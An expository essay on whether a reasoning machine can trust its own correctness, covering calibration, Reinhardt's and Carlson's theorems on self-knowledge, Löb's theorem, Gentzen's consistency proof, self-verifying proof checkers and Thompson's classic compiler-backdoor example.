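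Suppose that every day she names a temperature that she thinks the next day's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding. After 1,000 days, the maximum has exceeded it 800 times. Anyone else would conclude that her estimates are too low. But under her own distribution, the days are like tosses of a fair coin, so she must attribute the result to extraordinary bad luck and give the next day 50% again. Dawid saw this as a paradox. Forecasters are rarely well calibrated in practice, and no realistic forecaster would be so sure of herself.

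Without the second assumption, the result weakens. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein 1982) considers a forecaster who doesn't learn the outcomes, and a set of events whose order makes no difference to her. She expects to be calibrated on them only if she regards them as independent. M is in her position when it correctly claims that the stress stays below the limit at every step. Dawid's theorem is also of little use for M's bets on arithmetic, though it fits M's forecasts about steel better. The theorem assumes coherence, and a coherent M would already give every theorem of arithmetic credence 1, which no program can do. Logical inductors are calibrated without being fully coherent, but the proof of this comes from outside them.

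Calibration also takes little skill. *On Individual Risk* (2014) notes that a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is calibrated in a place where it rains every other day.

### Belot's complaint

In *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, Belot (2013) argues that this certainty is a fault in the theory. He starts from a 1985 result by David Oakes and Dawid that no forecasting method is calibrated for every possible sequence of weather. For example, if it snows on exactly the days when the forecast chance of snow is below 50%, every low forecast is too low and every high one is too high.

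Belot proves that such failure is typical in a topological sense, which can be explained with a game. Two players take turns extending a record of snowy and snowless days, each adding as many days as she likes. One player, the spoiler, wants to ruin the forecaster's calibration. On each turn she plays against the forecasts, as nature did above, until the forecasts on the low days or on the high days are off by at least a quarter on average. This happens again and again whatever the other player does, so the forecaster is never calibrated in the long run. Because the spoiler can always win, topologists regard the sequences on which the forecaster is calibrated as negligibly few.

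So the forecaster is certain of success, though she can prove that success is rare among the possibilities. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), Belot makes a similar charge about theorems implying that Bayesians are certain to converge to the truth. (Orgulity is an old word for pride.) He thinks a theory of rationality shouldn't require this kind of arrogance. He sees no special problem for statisticians who use Bayesian methods as a practical tool.

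Failure on "typical" sequences probably shouldn't worry anyone. If a forecaster gives heads a 50% chance on every toss of a coin, Belot's result implies that she isn't calibrated on typical sequences, because the proportion of heads in them doesn't settle at a half. But if the coin is fair, the proportion settles at a half with probability 1. So a property can be typical in Belot's sense and still have probability 0, and Belot himself notes that the topological and probabilistic notions of a small set sometimes conflict. His complaint is strongest when the forecaster has no particular reason to trust her initial distribution.

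Other replies change the theory. Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, points out that Belot's argument doesn't work against Bayesians who reject countable additivity, the rule that if infinitely many possibilities in a list exclude one another, the probability that one of them holds is the sum of their probabilities. Someone who rejects this rule can give each whole number probability 0 of winning a lottery and still be certain that some number will win. She can also rationally doubt that her opinions will converge to the truth. Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, accepts Belot's argument against agents with exact credences, but argues that it doesn't extend neatly to agents with imprecise ones, such as "somewhere between 0.6 and 0.8". He takes this as a reason to prefer imprecision.

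A forecaster can also achieve calibration by choosing her forecasts partly at random. According to *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that this can make her almost sure of being calibrated on any sequence, and later work found that randomly rounding the forecasts by a small amount is enough. The method requires that the weather being forecast not depend on the random choice made for that forecast. If a machine like M can make itself calibrated this way without understanding the weather, a calibrated record is poor evidence that it understands anything.

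### Correcting a credence for one's record

In practice, people do learn that they are overconfident, and *Second Guessing* (Roush, 2009) gives a rule for how to respond. Suppose you witnessed a murder and are 95% sure that John did it. You then learn from research that witnesses like you are right only 70% of the time when they are 95% sure. Under Roush's rule, you should lower your confidence that John did it to 70%.

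In general, let q be a sentence, n your credence in it, and z the objective probability of q when your credence in it is n. Then:

P(q, given that my credence in q is n and that q has probability z when it is n) = z

This follows almost directly from David Lewis's principle that your credence in something should match what you take its objective chance to be. It also makes sense as betting advice. If you paid 95 for each of a hundred bets that return 100 when you are right, and you were right about 70 times, you would spend 9,500, collect about 7,000 and lose about 2,500. The correction can also go upwards, so someone who is right 90% of the time when 60% sure should raise their credence to 0.90.

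Dawid had argued that it is incoherent to recalibrate forecasts like those in his theorem. The weather forecaster already used her whole record to arrive at 95%, so she can't use it again to change that figure. Your position is different because the research is news to you. It must be news if you follow Roush's rule and start with a credence of 0.95 that John did it. If you were already 99% sure that your credence was 0.95 and that this meant a 70% chance of being right, your credence that John did it couldn't exceed 0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01, or about 0.70. To start at 0.95, you must have given the bad news a probability of at most one in six.

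Roush accepts that self-doubt of this kind requires imperfect knowledge of one's own credences. She compares demanding perfect knowledge to demanding that rational people know exactly how many others have swine flu. Not everyone agrees, and she thanks the philosophers Brian Skyrms and Teddy Seidenfeld for being patient with her even though they believe she is incoherent.

The rule seems to start a regress. Once you have lowered your credence to 70%, you can ask how reliable you are when you are 70% sure, and then ask again about the credence that results. Roush replies that each question needs its own evidence. For the next step, the relevant record is the cases in which you began at 95% and corrected yourself to 70%, not every case in which you were 70% sure. If you have a thousand confident identifications on record, you may have corrected thirty of them in this way, and none of those a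 second time. You stop when the data run out, which she expects to happen very early, perhaps after one step. In her view, chronic second-guessers go wrong by treating each new doubt as the same question and answering it without evidence.

Critics of such rules dispute how much weight evidence about oneself should have. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, Anton and Ana reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and only Anton has reasoned correctly. Both then learn that people in their condition are right only 60% of the time. If each becomes 60% confident in their own conclusion, Anton gets no credit for having reasoned well. Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz therefore proposed in 2015 that both should be 60% confident in the conclusion that the evidence really supports. But Ana can't follow this advice, since she is wrong about which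 conclusion that is. Other critics think that Anton may keep his original confidence, because his inference is still correct even if there is reason to doubt him. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that any fully general rule is possible, since it would have to tell people how to respond rationally to evidence that they don't respond rationally to evidence.

Roush's rule also needs a figure for reliability, and there is no obvious way to get one for M's most important claims. The firm might find that M was right about 92% of the designs it could test by calculation. But that figure comes from easier cases and may not apply to claims about every step.

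M could fill the gap by marking its own answers, like a doctor who judges each diagnosis correct because he is confident in it. Sliwa and Horowitz's version of the rule prevents this if the doctor already has evidence that he is unreliable, because he must lower his confidence in each diagnosis before he marks it. The encyclopedia notes that it is unclear whether the rule also prevents this for someone who begins with no evidence about his reliability either way, as Roxanne did and M does.

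## Can a machine know which program it is and also that it is right?

Even if M has no evidence about its reliability, it can be sure that whatever it knows is true, provided it understands the word "know". Nobody can know a falsehood, so M doesn't need a proof in PA or a track record to be sure of this.

This seems to be just what M needs when a copy of M approves designs and M sees only the verdicts. M could reason from a verdict to a safe bridge in two steps:

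1. The copy's program has listed "the design is safe", so I know that the design is safe.
2. I know that the design is safe, so it is safe.

M can get from the verdict to "I know" only if it knows that the copy's program lists only what M knows. It can get from "I know" to the bridge only if it knows that its knowledge is true. Some machines can know one of these things, but no machine can consistently know both.

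### Adding "I know" to arithmetic

Logicians study this by adding a symbol K to the language of arithmetic and reading Kφ as "I know φ". K attaches to the sentence itself, whereas the box □ applies to the sentence's code number. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, explains that if K were a property of code numbers, the usual axioms for knowledge would be inconsistent, as in the knower paradox. The diagonal lemma works only for properties of code numbers, so when K attaches to sentences, the lemma can't by itself produce a sentence equivalent to "I do not know this sentence".

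Alexander (2011), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, identifies a machine with the list of sentences it knows, which may themselves contain K. He assumes the following:

- The machine knows every tautology and every axiom of PA.
- If it knows φ → χ and knows φ, it knows χ.
- It knows that it meets these conditions.
- What it knows is true: Kφ → φ.

A machine that lists nothing satisfies the last condition, because it knows nothing false, while a machine that lists every sentence violates it. A machine that lists exactly what follows from PA satisfies the condition if PA is sound, but doesn't know that it does.

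The machine knows that it is truthful if K(Kφ → φ) holds for every φ. It knows its own code if there is a particular number e such that K(Kφ ↔ program e lists φ) holds for every φ. William Reinhardt proved in the 1980s that no machine of this kind can know both things about itself.

Alexander gives a short proof. Suppose a machine knows that it is program e and that it is right. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D that PA proves equivalent to "program e does not list D".

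| Line | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D ↔ program e does not list D | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | KD ↔ program e lists D | the machine's code is e |
| 3 | KD ↔ ¬D | from 1 and 2 |
| 4 | KD → D | the machine is truthful |
| 5 | D | if D were false, 3 would give KD, and 4 would give D |
| 6 | KD | the machine knows 1, 2 and 4, and can derive 5 from them |
| 7 | ¬D | from 3 and 6 |

Lines 5 and 7 contradict each other. Only line 6 requires the machine to know that it is truthful, not just to be truthful. Line 2 turns "I know D" into a statement about numbers, so the diagonal lemma applies again.

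The machine doesn't have to recognise program e as its own. Suppose that program e in fact lists everything the machine knows, and that the machine knows, for each sentence φ, that if program e lists φ, then φ is true. If program e listed D, then D would be true, and so program e would not list it. The machine can therefore prove that program e does not list D, which is equivalent to D. But now the machine knows D, so program e does list it, and the machine can confirm this by running the program. Benacerraf (2003, first published in 1967) makes the same point about people in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*. If I am a machine, then for any machine with my program, I can't show that I can prove everything it can, even if I don't realise that it has my program.

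### A machine that knows it is truthful

A machine can easily know that it is truthful if it doesn't have to know its own code. Alexander starts with the axioms above and those of PA, and lets the machine know a sentence if it follows from these axioms and is true. Whether a sentence containing K is true depends on what the machine knows about simpler sentences, so we can settle these cases in order, starting with the simplest.

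This definition makes Kφ → φ true, because a sentence must be true to be known. Kφ → φ is also an axiom, so it meets both conditions and the machine knows it. The other axioms turn out to be true as well, and so does everything that follows from them. The truth condition therefore excludes nothing that follows from the axioms. The machine knows exactly these sentences, and a program can list them.

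Löb's theorem doesn't apply to this machine, since K is not a property of code numbers. For every design, the machine knows in advance that if it knows the design is safe, then the design is safe. But this knowledge is of little use. The axioms all remain true if we read Kφ as φ, and they then add nothing to PA, so the machine proves no arithmetic that PA doesn't. If a copy of the machine approves a design, the machine can't conclude that it knows the design is safe, because its axioms don't connect K with any program.

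### A machine that knows its own code

In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander (2013) builds a machine with the opposite strength. He uses Kleene's recursion theorem, which guarantees that any mechanical procedure for turning one program into another leaves at least one program's output unchanged.

For each number n, Alexander writes down a set of axioms: the axioms of PA, the rules for K without Kφ → φ, and the statement that the machine knows φ exactly if program n lists φ. The set also includes the statement that the machine knows each of these axioms. His procedure turns program n into a program that lists everything that follows from the axioms for n. By Kleene's theorem, there is an n for which program n already lists exactly that. Alexander's machine knows exactly what this program lists.

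For this n, the statement about the machine's code is true. The other axioms are also true, so everything that follows from them is true. We can therefore see from outside that the machine knows only truths, but by Reinhardt's theorem it can't know this itself.

If a copy of this machine approves a design, the machine can conclude "I know that the design is safe", but it can't infer from this that the design is safe. To infer that, it has to find the copy's proof or one of its own.

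A machine can know more about other machines than about itself. Alexander reports that there are infinite collections of machines in which each machine knows the code of every machine and knows that those below it in some ordering are truthful. If the machines also know some basic facts about ordinals, the ordering cannot contain an infinite descent. The machines that approve weaker and weaker successors, from T₅ down to PA, face a similar restriction.

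### Knowing that one is some program

A machine that knows it is truthful can't know which program it is, but it might still know that it is a program. Similarly, you can know that one of a million lottery tickets will win without knowing which one. Reinhardt distinguished three claims of increasing strength, and Koellner reports whether each is consistent with the axioms for arithmetic, knowledge and truth.

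| Claim | Order of the symbols | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Some program lists exactly what I know | ∃e | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| I know that some program lists exactly what I know | K∃e | Yes (Timothy Carlson) |
| There is a program of which I know that it lists exactly what I know | ∃eK | No (Reinhardt) |

Reinhardt conjectured that K∃e was consistent, and Carlson proved it in 2000. Carlson interprets "I know φ" as "φ follows from these axioms". The axioms include Kφ → φ, the claim that some program lists what the machine knows, and the statement that the machine knows each axiom. The claim about a program is true, because a program can list the axioms and everything that follows from them. It is harder to show that Kφ → φ is true, because this requires everything that follows from the axioms to be true, which requires the axioms themselves to be true, and Kφ → φ is one of them.

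In *Fast-collapsing theories*, Alexander (2013) explains how Carlson avoids this circle. Carlson replaces K with many operators, each for what the machine knows by a particular time, and numbers the times with ordinals. "If I know φ, I know that I know φ" then becomes "if I know φ by one time, I know by a later time that I knew it by the earlier one". What the machine knows by a given time concerns only what it knew before, so Carlson can show that the axioms are true at each time in turn.

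Carlson then has to remove the times again. He shows that if a sentence mentions only times before ε₀·n, where ε₀ is an ordinal, the machine knows it by ε₀·(n+1) only if it already knew it by ε₀·n. A single K can therefore replace all the others.

The proof needs difficult results about ordinals because, according to *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012), Carlson's machines know their own truthfulness without restriction. Alexander proves a weaker result with much smaller ordinals by letting the machine know less about how its knowledge works. For example, he drops the principle that if the machine knows φ, it knows that it knows φ. He also states the result more generally. If a truthful machine's knowledge is "generic" in a technical sense, the machine will remain truthful after it is taught that it is truthful. A machine's knowledge that it is some program is generic in this sense.

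By contrast, M became inconsistent when its designers added the axiom R, which asserts the consistency of the system that contains it. R describes M's axioms as a particular system of arithmetic, but Carlson's machine has no such description of itself. If the firm gave that machine a printout of its own program, the machine couldn't establish that the program lists only what it knows. It therefore can't rely on its copies' verdicts either.

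### What follows for people

Koellner reports that Gödel saw the same choice for the human mind. Gödel told the logician Hao Wang that a theorem-proving computer might be equivalent to our mathematical intuition, although he thought this very unlikely. If such a computer existed, he said, either we wouldn't know exactly how it was specified or we wouldn't know that it worked correctly.

Benacerraf similarly concluded that if he is a machine, he may be unable to find out which one, and then he can't obey the ancient command to know himself. Someone he told this to concluded that psychology as we know it is impossible, but Benacerraf didn't take sides. According to an appendix to his paper, the principles he uses about proof lead to a contradiction even without Gödel's theorems. Reinhardt's theorem is more secure, because Carlson's and Alexander's machines show that its assumptions contradict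 each other only in combination.

Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose tried to show that the mind is not a machine. Their arguments require that, for any program that might have the same output as their own minds, they can know that its output is true or at least consistent. Without this premise, the arguments show only that someone who knows their own reasoning is sound cannot know which program they are.

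The premise is very strong. Someone who could tell of every system whether it is consistent could settle every simple universal sentence of arithmetic. Koellner's example is PA with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as an extra axiom. This system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. When he wrote in 2018, the hypothesis was a major open problem, and the Clay Institute had offered a million dollars for its solution.

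In *Satan stultified*, a 1968 reply to Benacerraf, Lucas (2003) finds the claim "you are a machine, but you can't know which" empty. He compares the dispute to a contest in which his opponent names a program and Lucas asks whether it is consistent. If it isn't, it can't be equivalent to Lucas. If his opponent grants that it is, the program can't prove its own Gödel sentence, which Lucas concludes is true. He adds that it is a kind of inconsistency to maintain that he is some program when he can rule out each one in turn.

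But the opponent's concession only lets Lucas conclude that the Gödel sentence is true if the program is consistent, and the program can prove that too. So he hasn't ruled out any program that is in fact equivalent to him. Carlson's theorem also answers the charge of inconsistency, because all his axioms, including the claim that the machine knows it is some program, are true of the ordinary whole numbers. That claim also has substance, because if some program lists everything that people could ever prove, and all of it is true, then by Gödel's theorem there are truths of arithmetic that nobody could ever prove.

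Gaifman (2000), in *What Gödel's Incompleteness Result Does and Does Not Show*, calls a system recognizably valid if we can see that we should accept its theorems because it faithfully represents our mathematical reasoning. No such system can capture all of that reasoning, since we would go on to infer that the system is consistent. A system could still capture all of it without our being able to tell that it does. Gaifman concludes that if a computer running that system simulated everything we do in mathematics, we could not fully understand how it works.

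Gaifman argues that even someone with unlimited time and memory could not see that the program that simulates us is right, so the limit doesn't come from the program's length or our weak memory. By contrast, we understand PA's axioms and can see that they are true, even though some proofs in PA are too long for anyone to complete. Gaifman compares the limit to Spinoza's view that human beings are predetermined but feel free because they can't grasp their own nature. Spinoza could know that this was so in general, but not how it worked in detail. Similarly, we can reflect on parts of our reasoning but not on the whole.

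We could still believe that the program is consistent. Gaifman imagines that a superior being tells us so, or that the program has proved every major theorem we know and we have never found an error in its output. Gaifman adds that this doesn't distinguish people from computers, because a computer can also receive information from its environment. In *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* (Shapiro, 2006), a message to a mailing list, the logician Stewart Shapiro also points out that a person could have very good inductive evidence that they are a particular program.

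This way out works only if K stands for mathematical knowledge, because the seven-line proof makes no assumption about where the machine's knowledge comes from. If K also covered what the machine learns from testimony and experience, and the machine could reason freely from all of it, knowing its own code from a printout would lead to the same contradiction. The evidence can make M very confident that it is program e, or give it a kind of knowledge that K excludes. But M can't use "I am program e" and "what I know is true" together as premises in its mathematics.

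### Provable and true

Ordinary M has no symbol K, but for each sentence φ it can form the sentence □φ ∧ φ, "φ is provable, and φ". This combination behaves like knowledge in one respect. M can prove

(□φ ∧ φ) → φ

for every φ, because a conjunction implies each of its parts. By Löb's theorem, M can prove □φ → φ only for sentences that it can already prove.

If M is sound, everything provable is true, so "provable" and "provable and true" apply to the same sentences. M can't prove this in general, because proving that □φ implies □φ ∧ φ means proving local reflection for φ. George Boolos, Robert Goldblatt, and A. V. Kuznetsov and A. Y. Muravitski independently worked out the laws of "provable and true", which differ from those of "provable".

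M can write the combination separately for each sentence, but it has no single predicate that covers all sentences. M can't use the obvious definition, "x is the code of a sentence that is provable and true", because by Tarski's theorem it can't define "true". No other definition would work either. If M had such a predicate, it could prove φ from the claim that the predicate applies to φ, and it could prove that claim whenever it had proved φ. By Montague's result about knowledge, M would then be inconsistent.

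Marchal (2004), in *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*, adds an interpretation to this mathematics. In it, □ describes what the machine believes about the world and itself from a third-person point of view, and "provable and true" describes its first-person knowledge. He takes the idea from Plato's *Theaetetus*, where one proposed definition of knowledge is true opinion. Since no predicate in M's language expresses this knowledge, he concludes that the knower can't name itself and can't really believe that it is any machine described from outside. He suggests this may be why people hesitate to let a doctor replace their brain with a digital copy.

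On Marchal's view, a machine M can bet on its own correctness but not prove it. He defines betting on φ as □φ ∧ ¬□¬φ, meaning that M can prove φ and can't prove ¬φ. This kind of bet involves no odds or credences. A consistent M satisfies the definition for everything it proves, but it can never prove that it does. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so a proof that ¬φ has no proof would also show that M is consistent. M therefore relies on its own consistency for every conclusion it draws, but can't prove that it is consistent. Marchal calls a bet correct if φ is also true.

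The interpretation is more doubtful than the theorems. Solovay's system proves the sentence "PA is inconsistent, or every Goodstein sequence ends at 0" from the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. The sentence is also true, because Goodstein's theorem is true, but few philosophers would call this knowledge. Marchal can reply that he means only machines that prove nothing false, but the firm wants to know whether M is such a machine. He also argues that anyone who rejects his definition claims to be able to tell waking from dreaming. This doesn't seem to follow, since one can think that knowledge requires more than truth and proof without thinking that people can always tell when they have it.

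"Provable and true" doesn't help M with its copy's verdicts, because a verdict gives M only □φ. To establish □φ ∧ φ, M first has to establish φ.

### "And that program is me"

A machine trying to know which program it is faces another obstacle, unrelated to Gödel. In 1979 the philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag so he could tell him about it. Eventually he realised the bag was in his own trolley. He had known all along that the shopper with the torn bag was making a mess, but he stopped to fix the bag only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". Words like "I", "here" and "now", whose reference depends on who uses them and when, are called indexicals. Perry argued that no description can replace them in beliefs like this one.

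A printout of M's program is a description in this sense. M could study every line of it and work out what the program does with any input. But even a complete printout would not include the information "that program is me". If the engineers wrote "this is you" at the top, M would still have to take "you" to mean itself.

A message in the online discussion *questions on machines, belief, awareness, and knowledge* makes a related distinction. A machine can have a complete plan of itself, but having the plan is different from being the machine it describes, much as "I have two legs" is different from "I have a pain in a leg". You can count your legs in a photograph, but you can feel a pain even in a leg you have lost.

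Alexander's machine knows its own code because its designers give it axioms stating that "I know φ" holds exactly when program n lists φ. The "I" comes from K, not from the description of program n, so the machine doesn't discover that it is program n by reading the program.

This gap doesn't offer M a way around Reinhardt's theorem. For any program that in fact lists everything M knows, a contradiction arises if M proves that the program lists only truths, whether or not M knows that the program is its own.

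## Can a formal proof from outside settle the matter?

M can't prove that it is correct, but an outsider might be able to. A logician, or another program with a stronger system, could study M's axioms and code and try to prove that M lists only truths. The following argument leads to the conclusion that third-person methods of this kind, on their own, can't establish a self-correctness principle for M:

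1. Every formal proof belongs to some system.
2. If that system is M's own, or part of it, Löb's theorem blocks the proof.
3. If the system goes beyond M's, we now have to trust that system instead.
4. The proof is about a program that someone has described, and M has to recognise that program as itself.
5. M has to read and check the proof with the very faculties that are in question.

Premise 1 follows from what a formal proof is. The others are roughly right, but they have exceptions that matter to the firm.

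### What M's own system can still prove

Löb's theorem stops M from proving local reflection for its whole system, but not for parts of it. Suppose the firm lets the copy that approves designs use only a fixed, finite selection of PA's axioms, and let A be these axioms joined into one sentence. As we saw earlier, M can prove A, and can prove of any given sentence that if it is true, it is consistent. If φ were false, "A and not φ" would be true and therefore consistent, so A would not prove φ. Hence if A proves φ, φ is true. The same reasoning works when φ contains a variable, so M can prove once that every design the copy proves safe is safe, and then rely on a hundred verdicts without seeing the proofs.

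The copy can't use all of PA's induction axioms, but a large finite set of them would probably be enough for every proof about bridges that the firm needs. The result gives M no new reason to believe A, which was already one of its theorems.

Some much weaker systems can verify themselves in a different sense, one proof length at a time. A propositional proof system proves tautologies, which are sentences built with "and", "or" and "not" that are true whatever the truth values of their parts. For each length m, a series of tautologies expresses the claim that every proof of length m has a true conclusion. Pudlák reports that some natural systems prove these tautologies with proofs whose length grows only as a fixed power of the lengths involved. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because no single sentence covers all lengths. A simpler system called Resolution has short proofs of local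 reflection only for sentences that are not tautologies. M is nearly the opposite, since it can prove □φ → φ only for sentences it can prove.

### Gentzen's proof

In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that PA is consistent. His proof needs only primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), the finitist's theory, and induction along the ordinals below ε₀ for properties that a program can check. This induction implies that a calculation that keeps producing smaller ordinals below ε₀ must stop.

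We can write each of these ordinals as a finite expression, such as ω^ω + ω²·3 + 5, and a program can compute which of two expressions stands for the larger ordinal. Gentzen assigned an ordinal to every PA-proof and gave a mechanical procedure that would turn any proof of 0=1 into another proof of 0=1 with a smaller ordinal. For example, the procedure replaces a use of induction that leads to φ(7) with seven steps from φ(0). This can make the proof much longer, but it still lowers the ordinal. If PA proved 0=1, we could repeat the procedure forever and the ordinals would never stop falling, which the extra principle rules out.

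Goodstein's theorem depends on the same idea. The sequence that starts from 4 continues with 26 and 41. If we write each term in its current base and replace the base with ω, we get ω^ω, then ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, then ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. Changing the base from 2 to 3 does not change the ordinal, but subtracting 1 lowers it. The ordinals therefore keep falling until the sequence reaches 0.

Gentzen's system is weaker than PA in one way and stronger in another, so neither contains the other. PA allows induction for every formula, however many times it alternates "for every" and "there is". Gentzen needed induction only for properties that a program can check, but along a longer ordering than PA can justify.

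Premise 3 therefore needs some correction. The consistency formula is a simple universal sentence, and *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) notes that for such sentences we have to trust only that the outside system is consistent, not that it is sound. But if the outside system includes all of PA, its consistency already implies PA's, so the proof adds nothing. Gentzen's proof does add something, because it derives the consistency of infinitely many induction axioms from a theory that doesn't include them all.

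Whether this persuades a doubter depends on what she doubts. Suppose she accepts calculations with whole numbers but suspects that induction for very complex formulas might lead to a contradiction. She can see why descent along the smaller ordinals must end. For ordinals of the form ω·a + b, for instance, b can fall only finitely many times before a has to fall. Each time a falls, b may jump to any number, but a can fall only finitely many times. If similar reasoning convinces her for every ordinal below ε₀, she has a new reason to believe that PA is consistent.

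The difficulty is in the last step. For each of the ordinals ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, PA can prove that descent from it must end, but the usual proofs use induction for more and more complex formulas. If the doubter relies on these proofs, she uses the axioms she doubts. Gentzen gave a separate informal argument that the principle is constructively acceptable, and logicians still disagree about how much that argument assumes. The proof also can't help someone who shares Edward Nelson's doubts about 2ⁿ. Alfred Tarski, who had no such doubts, said Gentzen's proof made the consistency of arithmetic more evident to him by at most an epsilon, mathematicians' term for an arbitrarily small quantity.

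### Proof checkers that verify proof checkers

Proof assistants are programs that help people write and check formal proofs. In many of them, a small part called the kernel checks every inference, so errors elsewhere in the program can't let a false theorem through. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, Harrison (2006) set out to use HOL Light to verify its own kernel, which is about 400 lines long. HOL Light uses higher-order logic (HOL), which can quantify over sets of numbers, sets of such sets, and so on, and is much stronger than PA.

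By Gödel's theorem, HOL can't prove that HOL is consistent, so Harrison proved two similar results. He used ordinary HOL to prove that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent, and HOL with an extra axiom to prove that all of HOL is consistent.

Without the axiom of infinity, one can suppose there is only one basic object. Every type that HOL builds from it is then finite, and all these types fit inside one infinite set, which full HOL can provide. With the axiom of infinity, the set must hold the whole numbers, the sets of whole numbers, the sets of those sets, and so on without end. HOL can't prove that such a large set exists, so the extra axiom states that one does. Standard set theory can prove it.

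Harrison argues that the result without the axiom of infinity covers most practical worries. Almost all known bugs in implementations of HOL involved renaming variables. For example, a careless substitution can turn a function that always returns a fixed x into one that returns whatever input it receives. Such bugs lead to a contradiction with or without the axiom. However, Harrison's proof was about a detailed model of the code rather than the code itself, and it left out the rules for making definitions.

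In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added those rules and used a related proof assistant, HOL4. They proved that each rule of inference is sound, meaning that its conclusion holds in every model in which its premises hold. They could prove this within HOL itself because the result doesn't require that any model exists. Proving consistency does require a model, so they proved HOL consistent only without the axiom of infinity. They also implemented the kernel in CakeML, a programming language with a formal semantics, and proved that the implementation follows the rules of inference.

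Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) used the soundness theorem to obtain a reflection principle, under which any sentence that an inner copy of HOL proves is true in the outer HOL. M needs a principle like this to rely on its copy's verdicts. This requires an assumption about as strong as the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite number so large that ZFC, if consistent, can't prove it exists.

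Other projects have verified more of the program or more complicated logics:

| Project | What the proof covers | Where people carried it out | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milawa | The machine code prints only true theorems | HOL4 | None beyond HOL, which is stronger than Milawa's logic |
| Candle, a version of HOL Light | The machine code exports only valid theorems | HOL4 | A large enough universe of sets |
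| MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq | A checker for much of the core of the proof assistant Rocq is correct | Rocq | Calculations in Rocq's core always end, and a separate check on recursive definitions works |
| Lean4Lean | The main part of a checker for the proof assistant Lean is correct while the stock of definitions stays fixed | Lean | Several unproved conjectures about Lean's types |

Jared Davis designed Milawa to extend itself, and later worked with Magnus Myreen on the proof in HOL4. Milawa starts with a simple checker. A user can replace it with a more powerful one after proving that every theorem the new checker accepts also has a proof the old checker would accept. Löb's theorem doesn't block this, because the user's proof compares the two checkers and doesn't establish that either is right.

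Lean4Lean is less complete, but Carneiro reports in *Lean4Lean* that the program can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Checking Mathlib and the packages it depends on takes 59 minutes, compared with 45 for the official kernel. Carneiro has not yet verified the parts of the program that add definitions or handle inductive types, which are types built up step by step, as the whole numbers are built from zero by repeatedly adding one.

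The attempt has already exposed a serious bug. Lean stored a number with each expression to record whether it contained certain variables, and reserved 20 bits for it. If an expression was nested so deeply that the number didn't fit, Lean printed an error message but carried on with the value 0, which meant "no variables". It could then treat two different levels of its hierarchy of types as equal, which leads to a contradiction. Carneiro found the bug because he couldn't prove that this part of the program was correct. Lean's developers fixed it, but his verification still uses an assumption that he calls unsound. The assumption is false for some expressions, though the program can never reach them. A false assumption can be used to prove anything, so readers have to check that the rest of the proof doesn't use it that way.

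Carneiro also found an error in a proof from his 2019 thesis, and now lists several of its theorems as conjectures. He still believes them, and the thesis has another route to its main result, which is that Lean's logic, before some later additions, is consistent if ZFC remains consistent when we add any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. As of January 2026, nobody had yet formalised the proof that Lean's logic is sound, according to the abstract of a POPL talk, *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*. The MetaRocq team likewise found a bug in Rocq while working on a theorem about removing unused variables.

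### From the program to the machine

M can't tell from a proof about a described program that it is that program, and by Alexander's dichotomy it can't know both its exact code and its own truthfulness. The firm can still use the proof, because it isn't trying to recognise itself, but it has to know whether the computer in its office runs the program in the proof.

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the operating system Unix, showed how hard this can be to establish. A compiler translates a program's source code, which people can read, into code that a machine can run. Compilers are programs too, and a compiler can usually translate its own source code. Thompson described this trick:

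1. Change the compiler's source code so that when it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password.
2. Add a second change, so that when the compiler translates a compiler, it inserts both changes.
3. Translate this source code, install the resulting compiler, and restore the original source code.

Anyone who reads the compiler's source code will now find nothing wrong with it. But when the installed compiler translates that code, it produces another compiler with both changes. If someone did this to M's compiler, the running machine could list falsehoods even with a valid proof that M's source code is correct.

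David A. Wheeler described a defence in 2005. We translate the compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then use the result to translate the same source code again. If nobody has tampered with the original compiler and translation always gives the same output for the same input, the final program should match the original compiler bit for bit. The second compiler can contain errors, as long as it doesn't contain the same trick. Candle narrows the gap in another way, because its proof covers the machine code. That proof still relies on a mathematical description of the processor, and HOL4, the program used to check the proof, runs on an unverified compiler.

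The gap also causes trouble without any tampering. Lean counts the references to each object in memory so that it can reuse the memory when none are left. The counter had 32 bits, and according to the September release notes by Lean (2026), a specially built input could push it past its maximum on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. Lean would then reuse memory that the kernel still needed, which could lead to a proof of a contradiction. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported the bug after using the company's internal models. A proof that the kernel follows Lean's logic would not have revealed the bug unless it also covered memory management.

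In the same month, the security firm Trail of Bits made Lean display check marks next to a nonsensical proof of Fermat's last theorem. The firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces this to a function that cuts up strings of text, rather than to the kernel's rules. Lean's developers fixed a memory error in that function and a mismatch between its running code and its definition in Lean's logic.

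### Checking with a second checker

Harrison gives two reasons not to worry that a bug in HOL Light let him "prove" that it has no bugs. First, it would be a strange coincidence if a bug that had never appeared elsewhere showed up in this one proof. Second, HOL Light can export its proofs to Isabelle, a proof assistant with a similar logic but very different code, which is unlikely to have the same bugs. So whoever reads the proof doesn't have to rely only on the faculties in question, as premise 5 suggests.

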